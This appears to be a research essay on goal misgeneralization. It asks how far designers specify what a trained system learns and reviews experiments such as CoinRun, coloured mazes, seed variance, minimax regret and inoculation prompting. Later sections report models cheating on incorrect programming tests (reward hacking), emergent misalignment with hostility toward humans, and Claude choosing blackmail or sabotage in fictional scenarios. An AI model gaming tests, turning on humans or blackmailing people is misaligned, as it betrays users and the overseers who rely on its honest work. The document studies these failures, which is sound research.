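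Floridi and colleagues also had to answer the objection that their account was empty. They allow that a type of software can "misfunction", meaning that it does its job but has an unwanted side effect that comparable software avoids. A referee asked what the comparison would be if the world had only one word processor, and it restarted whenever someone switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text. Floridi and colleagues thought it would be vacuous to answer "the same program without the restarts", so they turned to the requirements for such a program and asked whether another program could in principle meet them without restarting.

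Their test is whether people could avoid the effect without extraordinary effort. An oven that scorches the floor because its makers left out a heat shield is therefore misfunctioning, but a petrol car that pollutes is not, at least while no comparable car runs cleanly. Similarly, calling a training setup wrong should take more than imagining a perfect one. For CoinRun, an easy alternative is to add a few levels with randomly placed coins. If designers know of no better alternative, the charge that they specified badly is much weaker, even if the system does as much harm.

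de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that every software failure is either a hardware fault or a design error. They find two assumptions behind it: that a program is a self-contained unit, and that its engineers use it to exert complete control over the machine. Neither is true of current practice, they argue. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many people take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary for the worse without any hardware failure or design error. In a summary of the paper, de Haas (2025) writes that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

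Their subject is software in general, but complete control is even less plausible for neural networks, because their designers don't write the parameters. This weakens the inference from "the designers' choices fixed the result" to "the designers specified the result", since people can fix a result without specifying it, as when someone shuffles a pack of cards.

### Biases that designers choose for their effect

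The card example suggests an intermediate rule, under which an inductive bias counts as specified only if the designers chose it for its effect on how the system generalizes.

A team that adds Barrett and Dherin's penalty on steep slopes to the loss to improve accuracy on new images has specified the bias. If another team increases the step size only to finish training sooner, the larger steps have a similar effect, but the rule doesn't count that bias as specified because the team chose them to save time.

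This rule avoids the emptiness argument, because a system can still fail to generalize as the designers intended when they chose the bias. Oddly, it also implies that two teams could train identical agents under different specifications, if one chose its step size for speed and the other chose the same step size for its effect on generalization. Turner's example makes this easier to accept, because in it the same definition was a specification for one person and a theory for another.

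Turner's test exposes a deeper problem with the rule. If the penalty failed to improve accuracy, the first team would drop it but still want accuracy, so the bias is only a means to the intended effect. Strictly, then, the rule adds intended effects to the specification, but not the biases themselves.

That still improves on the feedback-only view, because designers can intend effects that their scoring function does not cover. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, for example, the reward did not determine whether a red line or a yellow gem should count. If the designers had picked a network because they expected it to attend to shape over colour, they would have specified the line, and an agent that went for the gem would have violated their specification.

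Most biases are chosen less deliberately. Teams often use an optimizer with its default settings. Accepting a default without thinking about it can sometimes specify something. For example, a customer who orders a door without mentioning the handle has in effect asked for the standard handle. This works because the customer and the joiner both know what the standard handle is, and the customer could have asked for another. A team can change its default optimizer, but it seldom knows which goals the optimizer makes a model more likely to learn, and the people who set the default probably don't know either. Leaving the default in place therefore expresses no preference about coins and walls.

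Designers do not specify an effect just by knowing that it will occur. Car engineers know that their cars will pollute and build them anyway, and Floridi and colleagues describe the pollution as foreseeable but not intended. Similarly, if a team knew that its optimizer favoured walls and used it anyway, it would be strange to say that the team had specified an interest in walls. The team would still be responsible for the result, however widely one defines "specification".

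A default can also become a specification later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new specifications sometimes emerge from earlier incorrect designs or uses, citing the "resend" function of Google's email service as an example. Similarly, a team might discover that its default step size helps its systems generalize as intended, and keep it for that reason. Under the intermediate rule, the effect is then specified for later training runs, but not for the runs in which the team discovered it. How much of a training setup can count as specified therefore depends on how much designers know about the goals that different biases favour.

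## How CoinRun and similar failures are classified under each definition

Under each definition, a specification is correct if the designers want every policy that satisfies it, misspecified if they want none of them, and underspecified if they want only some. A policy satisfies the feedback-only specification if it scores as well as possible everywhere. It satisfies the feedback-and-data specification if it scores about as well as possible in training, and the whole-setup specification if the setup produces it with at least one random seed.

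The table below shows the results of these tests for the best-known cases. If a system fails even though its entry in the feedback-only column is "correct", the failure is goal misgeneralization in the standard sense.

| Case | Feedback-only | Feedback-and-data | Whole-setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end: agent runs past moved coins | Correct | Underspecified | Misspecified |
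| CoinRun, coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level: agent succeeds | Correct | Underspecified | Correct |
| Monster Gridworld: agent keeps gathering useless shields | Correct | Underspecified | Misspecified |
| Anti-expert: agent follows a bad guide | Correct | Underspecified | Misspecified |
| Keys and Chests: agent collects keys it can't use | Correct | Underspecified | Misspecified |
| Maze with cheese: agent goes to the cheese's old corner | Correct | Underspecified | Misspecified |
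| Tree Gridworld: agent cuts down all the trees | Correct | Depends on which experience counts | Misspecified at first, correct later |
| Arithmetic prompt: model asks needless questions | Correct | Underspecified, unless the written instruction counts | Misspecified |
| Skin lesions: classifier relies on surgical ink | Correct | Misspecified | Misspecified |
| Maze with a yellow gem and a red line | Unclear | Underspecified | Misspecified if designers wanted lines |
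| Maze with a yellow gem and a green line | Unclear | Underspecified | Underspecified |
| InstructGPT: model gives advice on robbery | Depends on the raters | Depends on the raters | Misspecified |
| Boat race: agent circles for points | Misspecified | Misspecified | Misspecified |

The entries in the whole-setup column rest on the assumption that further training runs would have the same outcome as the published ones. Researchers have checked this in only some of these cases.

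### CoinRun with the coin near the end

Ordinary CoinRun gets a different result in each column because its rule is right, its training levels fit two goals, and the agent reliably learns the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues found this behaviour across several random seeds, and Shah and colleagues reproduced it with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident.

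Shah and colleagues also varied where the coin could appear in training. When it could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. These training levels still left the goal underspecified, because an agent that ran to the last fifth before looking for a coin would also have earned full reward on all of them, but would have ignored any coin it passed earlier in a test level. The learning procedure instead produced agents that looked for coins throughout the level, although training gave no reward for doing so.

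The feedback-and-data reading puts both versions of CoinRun in the same category, although one failed and the other worked. The whole-setup reading separates them, which is an advantage. But it does so in hindsight, because one can't tell from the descriptions of the two setups how far from the end a coin must sometimes appear before agents start to look for it everywhere.

### An illustrative calculation

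A hypothetical learner shows how inductive bias and data trade off. It starts with a weight of 0.9 on the policy "go right" and 0.1 on the policy "get the coin". After each level, it multiplies each weight by that policy's chance of earning the reward there, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

If the coin is at the end, both policies are certain to get it, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however many such levels the learner sees. Now suppose the designers move the coin, and running right gets it half the time by luck. After n levels of this kind, the weight on "go right" is

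0.9 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1) = 9 / (9 + 2ⁿ)

The learner's weight on going right is 82% after one changed level, 36% after four and about 0.9% after ten, so changing the levels could have prevented the failure. The designers could also have prevented it by keeping the original levels and swapping the learner's starting weights, so that it favoured the coin throughout.

The formula also gives the number of moved coins needed to offset the learner's starting odds. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of going right take about three, since 2³ = 8, and odds of a million to one take about twenty. If the learner started with no weight at all on "get the coin", no amount of data would help.

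Once the coin has been moved a single time in training, only "get the coin" does as well as possible there, so the feedback and data are now correct. But the learner still puts 82% of its weight on going right. Goal misgeneralization can therefore also occur under the feedback-and-data reading if the bias is strong compared with the evidence against it.

A real network doesn't store a list of weighted policies, and ten is not an estimate of how many levels it needs. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 levels, changed the behavior of most CoinRun agents.

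That experiment also shows that the result of the feedback-and-data test depends heavily on how strictly the designer reads the word "about." An agent that ignored the coin lost at most roughly 0.8% of its training reward. A designer who accepts any policy within 1% of the best score would still call those levels underspecified, but one who requires 0.5% would call them correct. Monster Gridworld raises the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues point out that its agent had enough information to tell the goals apart, because it sometimes got points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that ignored this could still do well in training.

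### Imperfect proxies and misleading data

The proxy goal matched the reward perfectly during training in CoinRun, but not in Keys and Chests, a game that Langosco and colleagues built. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although at least half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

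An agent that cared only about keys would have opened chests only by accident, so the training rewards counted against that goal, but not against the goal of fetching every key and also opening chests. Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. Each key opens a chest, so each is worth fetching. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, the last four keys are worth nothing. The agent had learned that every key is worth fetching, which was true in every training maze, and nothing in its feedback showed that this depended on there being enough chests. The imperfect proxy therefore makes less difference to the classification than it first appears, because a slightly more complicated goal fits the data almost perfectly.

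The same is true of a maze where the agent has to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent kept going there even after the researchers moved the cheese. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was. However, an agent that went to the region and then looked for cheese would still have found it every time. A similar gap in the data did no harm in CoinRun, but the two experiments used different games and training algorithms, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

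Training data can also favor a bad solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecified failures, in which the training data fit both good and bad solutions, from structural ones, in which the solution that fits best is bad. One of their structural examples is a system that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. They may have relied on information that the photographs lack, so the most accurate classifier for these photographs has to use the ink. That classifier does badly on patients whom no doctor has marked.

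Every label in such a dataset can be right, so there is no specification failure under the feedback-only reading. Under the feedback-and-data reading, the dataset is misspecified because the policy that performs best in training is one the designers don't want. The remedy also differs from CoinRun's, where a different inductive bias could have produced a better agent without lowering training reward, whereas a classifier that ignored the ink would score lower in training.

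### Cases where the data are hard to pin down

The feedback-and-data reading assumes that someone can say what the training data are. This is difficult in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld because the agent learns continuously and its own actions determine what it experiences. It gets a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the trees died out permanently.

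Before the trees ran out, the agent's experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The goal was underspecified if the data include only this experience, but the specification was correct if they also include what happened next, because only sustainable chopping does well then. The essay *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* looks for a root cause and finds no obvious fault in the environment, the reward or the algorithm.

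In another of Shah and colleagues' cases, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received no further training, only a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each dialogue, the computer asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

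The ten dialogues fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question first". But the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once the values of all the variables were known. The specification was underspecified if it consists only of the dialogues, but if it includes the instruction, it was correct and Gopher violated it. Gopher's tendency to follow the pattern of the examples came from its earlier training on text, which the prompt's writers did not control.

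### One agent with two proxy goals

Each row of the table treats a system as having one goal, but the CoinRun agent arguably had two, since its critic valued the end wall while its actor went straight through it. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor learns partly from the critic's estimates, so the critic is in effect part of the actor's scoring function. On this view, goal misgeneralization happened twice. The critic learned to value the wall although the reward was for the coin, and the actor learned to go right although the critic valued the wall. Langosco and colleagues warn that a mismatch between actor and critic could make an agent misbehave even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

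This is awkward for anyone who says the setup specified the goal of going right, because the same setup also produced a critic that assigned high value to something else. Defenders of the whole-setup reading can answer that the actor's behaviour is what counts, since the designers deploy the actor. But designers who inspected only the critic to learn what their setup had specified would have got the wrong answer.

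### Colour, shape and the random seed

Nearly everyone agrees on what the agent did wrong in CoinRun, but the maze with coloured objects is less clear. Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to reach a yellow line in the maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The agent's inductive bias seems to favour colour over shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies a weakness in this result. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased lines about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have passed over the red line because it couldn't see it.

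They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line under the same procedure with different random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. In both tests, most agents still found their way through the maze efficiently.

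The way computers store colour seems to explain this. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. An agent that uses the red grid can easily detect a yellow gem but has difficulty detecting a green line. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these are the agents that chose the line. The agents' apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore have depended largely on which grid they used.

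To test this, they trained agents on black backgrounds and compared each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which is good support for the explanation but less than they had expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which on a black background shows up in only one grid. Those agents should have had no arbitrary choice to make, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers could not explain.

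Suppose the designers wanted agents that seek lines. When tested with the green line, the same setup produces some agents that do this and others that do not, so the goal is underspecified even on the whole-setup reading. However, the seed in this study determined the training levels as well as the network's starting parameters, so the agents had the same distribution of levels but not exactly the same levels.

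More recent work makes it even harder to say whether convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, favour shape or colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and then offered them pairs of other objects. In the 12 agents that had learned to seek a single object, shape tended to matter more than colour. These agents were convolutional networks, as were Langosco and colleagues'. A team that chose such a network because it expected the agent to attend to shape would have been right about Brown and Young's agents but usually wrong about Langosco and colleagues'.

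### Whether a preference that changes with the seed is specified

D'Amour and colleagues found the same sensitivity to seeds in practical systems. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. One of their simplest examples has no neural network in it. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person is infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. To take illustrative numbers, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the share of people infected at the peak is

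1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

which is 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted a model of this type to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how it would rank on pixelated ones.

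Another experiment bears more directly on which rule a system has learned. Researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then trained each version 20 times to work out what a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right, but the correlation between their association of occupations with men or women and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The researchers conclude that reliance on such shortcuts is "underspecified by the model architecture, learning algorithm, and training data". These are the main parts of the whole-setup specification, so even a specification that includes them may not determine what a system learns.

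The problem persists in recent work. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech recognition system. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, and the best copy on the first test was the worst on the second. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests several ways to prevent misbehaviour that a language model learned in one context from spreading to others. Only one method worked with every seed.

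Some results vary less between training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs of language models, found that models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two outliers whose training loss had jumped suddenly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models with different seeds and found that larger models became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent but could still predict the agents' preferences fairly well from the sequence of objects each had trained on. They could not have done so if the preferences had depended mostly on chance.

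When nearly all seeds produce the same preference in the agent, as in ordinary CoinRun, that preference comes from the training setup, and designers who knew about it could use it deliberately. If the preference varies by seed, the designers have at most specified how likely each one is. They can choose the seed, but they can't express a wish about gems and lines by picking 8 instead of 7, because nobody knows which preference either seed will produce until training is over.

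A team could get round this by training 100 agents, testing them all and keeping one that pursues lines. It would then have chosen a seed for its effect, but only as a means of passing the test, and the test is what specifies lines. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy, in which designers add criteria for choosing among models that do equally well in training.

The remedy depends on designers thinking of the right tests. Among D'Amour and colleagues' language models, success on one test of reasoning was usually a poor predictor of success on another, so a model chosen for doing well on one test may do badly on others. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces this behaviour, a team that trains ten agents has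 about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need around 1,500 runs for a 95% chance.

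## What experiments show about choosing how a system generalizes

Designers can choose an inductive bias for its effect only if they can predict that effect. Researchers can test such predictions by changing something about the training other than the reward and checking whether the system generalizes as they expected. They have varied the training objective, the learning algorithm, the order of training tasks, and the text around a language model's examples.

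### Training for the worst levels instead of the average

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the reward function stays the same but training combines the rewards from different levels in a new way. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy on a level ℓ:

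G(π; ℓ) = max_π′ V(π′; ℓ) − V(π; ℓ)

Here V(π; ℓ) is the expected reward of policy π on level ℓ. Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across mixes of levels.

Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1. On a share α of the training levels, a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still lose more than C of the true reward; on the rest, the proxy is harmless. After deployment, the share of levels that separate the two goals rises to β. Training is imperfect and may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

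A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of a share α of the training levels, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training could therefore return this policy, which would lose more than βC after deployment. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 after deployment.

Minimax regret rules this out. The policy can see which level it is on, so the best possible policy has no regret on any level. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix after deployment, so in the example it would lose at most 0.02 there. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it is much harder to get within 0.02 of the best on the worst mix than on average. The first result also shows only that ordinary training may go wrong. Whether it does depends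 on inductive biases, which the proof does not account for.

The researchers tested both kinds of training on a simulated mouse in three types of maze. The mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or collect keys and open chests. The share of training levels that separated the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Every run used the same network and the same method of updating the policy. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed mix, whereas the regret-based methods stored and reused levels where the agent's estimated regret was high. The more advanced of these methods also edited stored levels to make similar ones.

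Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key mazes unless about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the dish maze 1% was enough, and 2% had been enough in CoinRun. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels did so. The most advanced method worked in all three mazes even when only 0.001% did, provided it had access to the best possible score on each level.

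Designers seldom know that score. When the advanced method had to estimate it from the agent's own best result on a level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck, and the method underestimated its regret. The approach also assumes that the reward is reliable on unusual levels and that designers can train on them. If no training level separated the goals, the approach worked only when the edits could create one that did.

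Whether the specification changed depends partly on how "scoring function" is defined. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the designers changed the scoring function, even though the mouse got the same reward for cheese throughout. Their function s(f_θ, D_train) scores a policy on all its training data together, so an average over levels is a different score from the result on the worst mix of levels.

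The feedback-and-data reading explains the repair better, because the regret-based methods usually gave the agent more of the levels on which ignoring the cheese reduced its reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that designers can correct a goal by changing which levels an agent trains on. The network never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether designers can choose a network for its bias.

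### Letting a person choose between two goals

Armstrong and colleagues changed the learning algorithm. Their agent first learned from rewards on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without rewards, and saved images from them. The algorithm compared these images with the earlier situations that had or had not earned a reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

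A person can look at one typical image for each of the two candidates and pick the right candidate, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate in place of a real reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%, and the standard agent got it in 59.13%.

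The standard agent had no extra practice on levels with moved coins, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders also can't tell why it proposed these two goals out of all those that fit the training rewards. Its biases determined which goals the person could choose between, but the choice itself is a specification in the ordinary sense, because the person said which goal they wanted.

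### Predicting preferences from earlier training

Earlier training can act as an inductive bias, since it affects what a system learns next. In Brown and Young's maze experiment, 298 agents trained on either one object or two objects one after the other, then chose between objects in 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often.

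In their model of how these preferences form, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on an object raises that sum to a fixed level. In a simplified version, the level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. If the agent next trains on a black cross, that object is already worth 0.5, so training adds 0.25 each to "black" and "cross". The agent ends with 0.5 for red, 0.75 for cross and 0.25 for black, so it still values red more than black even though the second stage never rewarded red. If the stages come in the opposite order, black ends at 0.5 and red at 0.25.

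The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It describes each agent with ten numbers, although the network has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

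This is strong evidence of foresight, although Brown and Young had to observe many similar agents before they could make predictions. They varied the objects and their order but used only one type of network and one training algorithm. Designers could use such a predictive model to choose training tasks for their effect on an agent's preferences, but they would not yet know what a different type of network would do.

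### Language models that learned to choose option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded the models for choosing the right answer. The right answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while the other version had the same questions and answers with the options in random order.

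The reward was correct for every question in both versions. After training with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of new questions with shuffled options correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the right answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% correctly. Larger models in the same family stayed accurate after training on the same questions and rewards. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model from another family, chose A 94% of the time.

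Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. In Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on about 19% of test questions according to an automatic check of the numbers, but on 66% according to another language model that judged the reasoning. This gap makes the exact rate uncertain, but even the lower figure is good evidence that the model kept some of its skill while pursuing the wrong goal.

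Moving the answers in the training set was enough to change what a model learned, which supports the feedback-and-data reading. The comparison between models supports the claim that inductive bias matters, but the models differed in size, earlier training and other respects, so designers couldn't use these results to decide which feature to change.

Another 200 training steps with shuffled answer options repaired some models. Others kept choosing A, sometimes on subjects the training had not covered. In two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on a test of 50 science, logic and management questions. The test is small, but the result gives designers a reason to check a repair on tasks other than the one they used to make it.

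### Building a bias on purpose

In the multiple-choice experiment, the models' biases came from earlier training by other people. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, instead gave a model a bias of their own design. They labelled each of 375 questions "Distribution: A" in some training examples and "Distribution: B" in others. The examples taught the model two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model used each character about half the time.

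The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training only on questions labelled B produced the opposite pattern. The questions differed only in their labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Reward had selected a character that answered questions with the trained label and refused all others.

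Their mathematical model also shows how training can strengthen a bias that the reward doesn't favour. Suppose policy i has weight wᵢ and expected reward rᵢ, so that the average reward is J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. The weights are wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ, and training changes the numbers η in the direction that raises J fastest. This gives dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J). If policies 1 and 2 tie for the highest reward r*, then

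d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − J)

The right-hand side is positive if policy 1 starts with more weight and some worse policy keeps the average below r*. Policy 1's lead over policy 2 then grows, even though both earn the same reward. Levels that didn't separate the goals left the odds at 9 to 1 in the earlier illustrative learner, but here they would increase the odds.

This experiment comes close to showing that designers can choose a bias, because the researchers built one and it had the effect they intended. But they did this by showing the model how each character behaves on both kinds of question, so the model had already seen the refusals even though the reward stage did not include them. The experiment therefore shows that designers can teach a model a behaviour that later training then selects, which is easier than predicting how a system will handle situations that none of its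 training covered.

### Changing the prompt without changing the answer

Designers can also alter what a language model learns from an answer by changing the instructions that come before it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on the same mathematics answers, written in Spanish and in capital letters, with different instructions. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it for testing, the model almost never used Spanish, though it still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals reduced the use of capitals instead of Spanish.

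Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. A simple case shows how this could work. If a model gives an option probability p, training on an example of that option raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, so the score rises by about a tenth as much.

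The researchers tested the idea by first teaching another model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations could suppress a habit only after the model had learned the associations. This is useful evidence because the effect of the same instruction depended on what the model already knew.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always had high scores and the others always had low ones. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance restored most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about an unrelated feature were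 much less effective.

To find a way to pick good instructions in advance, the same team measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it suppressed the behaviour afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases, so the first measure accounted for about a third to four-fifths of the variation in the second. In a fifth case, the method failed because none of the instructions brought out the behaviour. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

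Designers who use this technique can partly choose how a model generalizes by exploiting a bias that they inherited. The instruction is part of the training data, and its effect depends on how the model already interprets the words. It requests the behaviour that the designers want to avoid, so it isn't a standard for the finished system. *Inoculation Prompting* has led to more selective versions of the technique. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposing prompts.

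### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Changing the prompt can also make a model worse. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini had to solve programming problems that each came with an incorrect test. When the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests no matter what, the model cheated 28% of the time by writing code to fit the incorrect test. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and then trained the model on them without that prompt.

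The newly trained model cheated more often than the original on problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the researchers left the prompt in place during training. The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning that preceded them mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. In some of this reasoning, cheating was considered and then rejected.

The researchers distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. It is less clear whether the feedback was correct, because training taught the model to imitate the reasoning as well as the code, and only the code had "perfect labels". If the scoring function covers the whole response, it rewarded some reasoning that the designers didn't want.

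The study used only 146 training examples. It also didn't test a version with the reasoning removed, which readers suggested and the researchers agreed would be valuable. The same examples reduced cheating in two newer models that had cheated often before training, though by less than training with the original prompt did. A designer would therefore have to know how often a model already cheats to predict even whether these examples would increase or reduce its cheating. Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure by training a model to give, under more permissive prompts, the responses it had given when told not to misbehave.

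### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Models trained to write insecure code sometimes also begin to express hostility to humans or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow policy of writing bad code and a general policy of behaving badly, so a model's inductive biases help determine which one it learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that models learn the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

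Zhang and colleagues tried to shift this preference through the optimizer. They trained one model on the same risky financial advice while varying the schedule that set the size of the training steps. A schedule that led to the narrow solution should have produced a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. None of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* clearly did this.

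The result counts against the idea that designers can easily get a different goal by adjusting the optimizer. But it covers only one model, one dataset and one kind of adjustment, and a different network or a penalty on broad changes might work better. The researchers had more success predicting how harmless the model's answers would be after the training. The model's internal activity on test questions beforehand accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness.

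*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreed explanation for such broad effects. Measurement is also a problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length explained most of an apparent cure, in which a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of a disagreement over whether adding harmless examples helps to differences in the length of the test prompts. A designer who overlooked such details could credit a repair to the wrong cause.

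### Training models on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why Anthropic's model Claude sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios. It considers three explanations: Claude's training had rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalized badly, or gaps in its safety training had left it to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It concludes that the third is largely right, partly because Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

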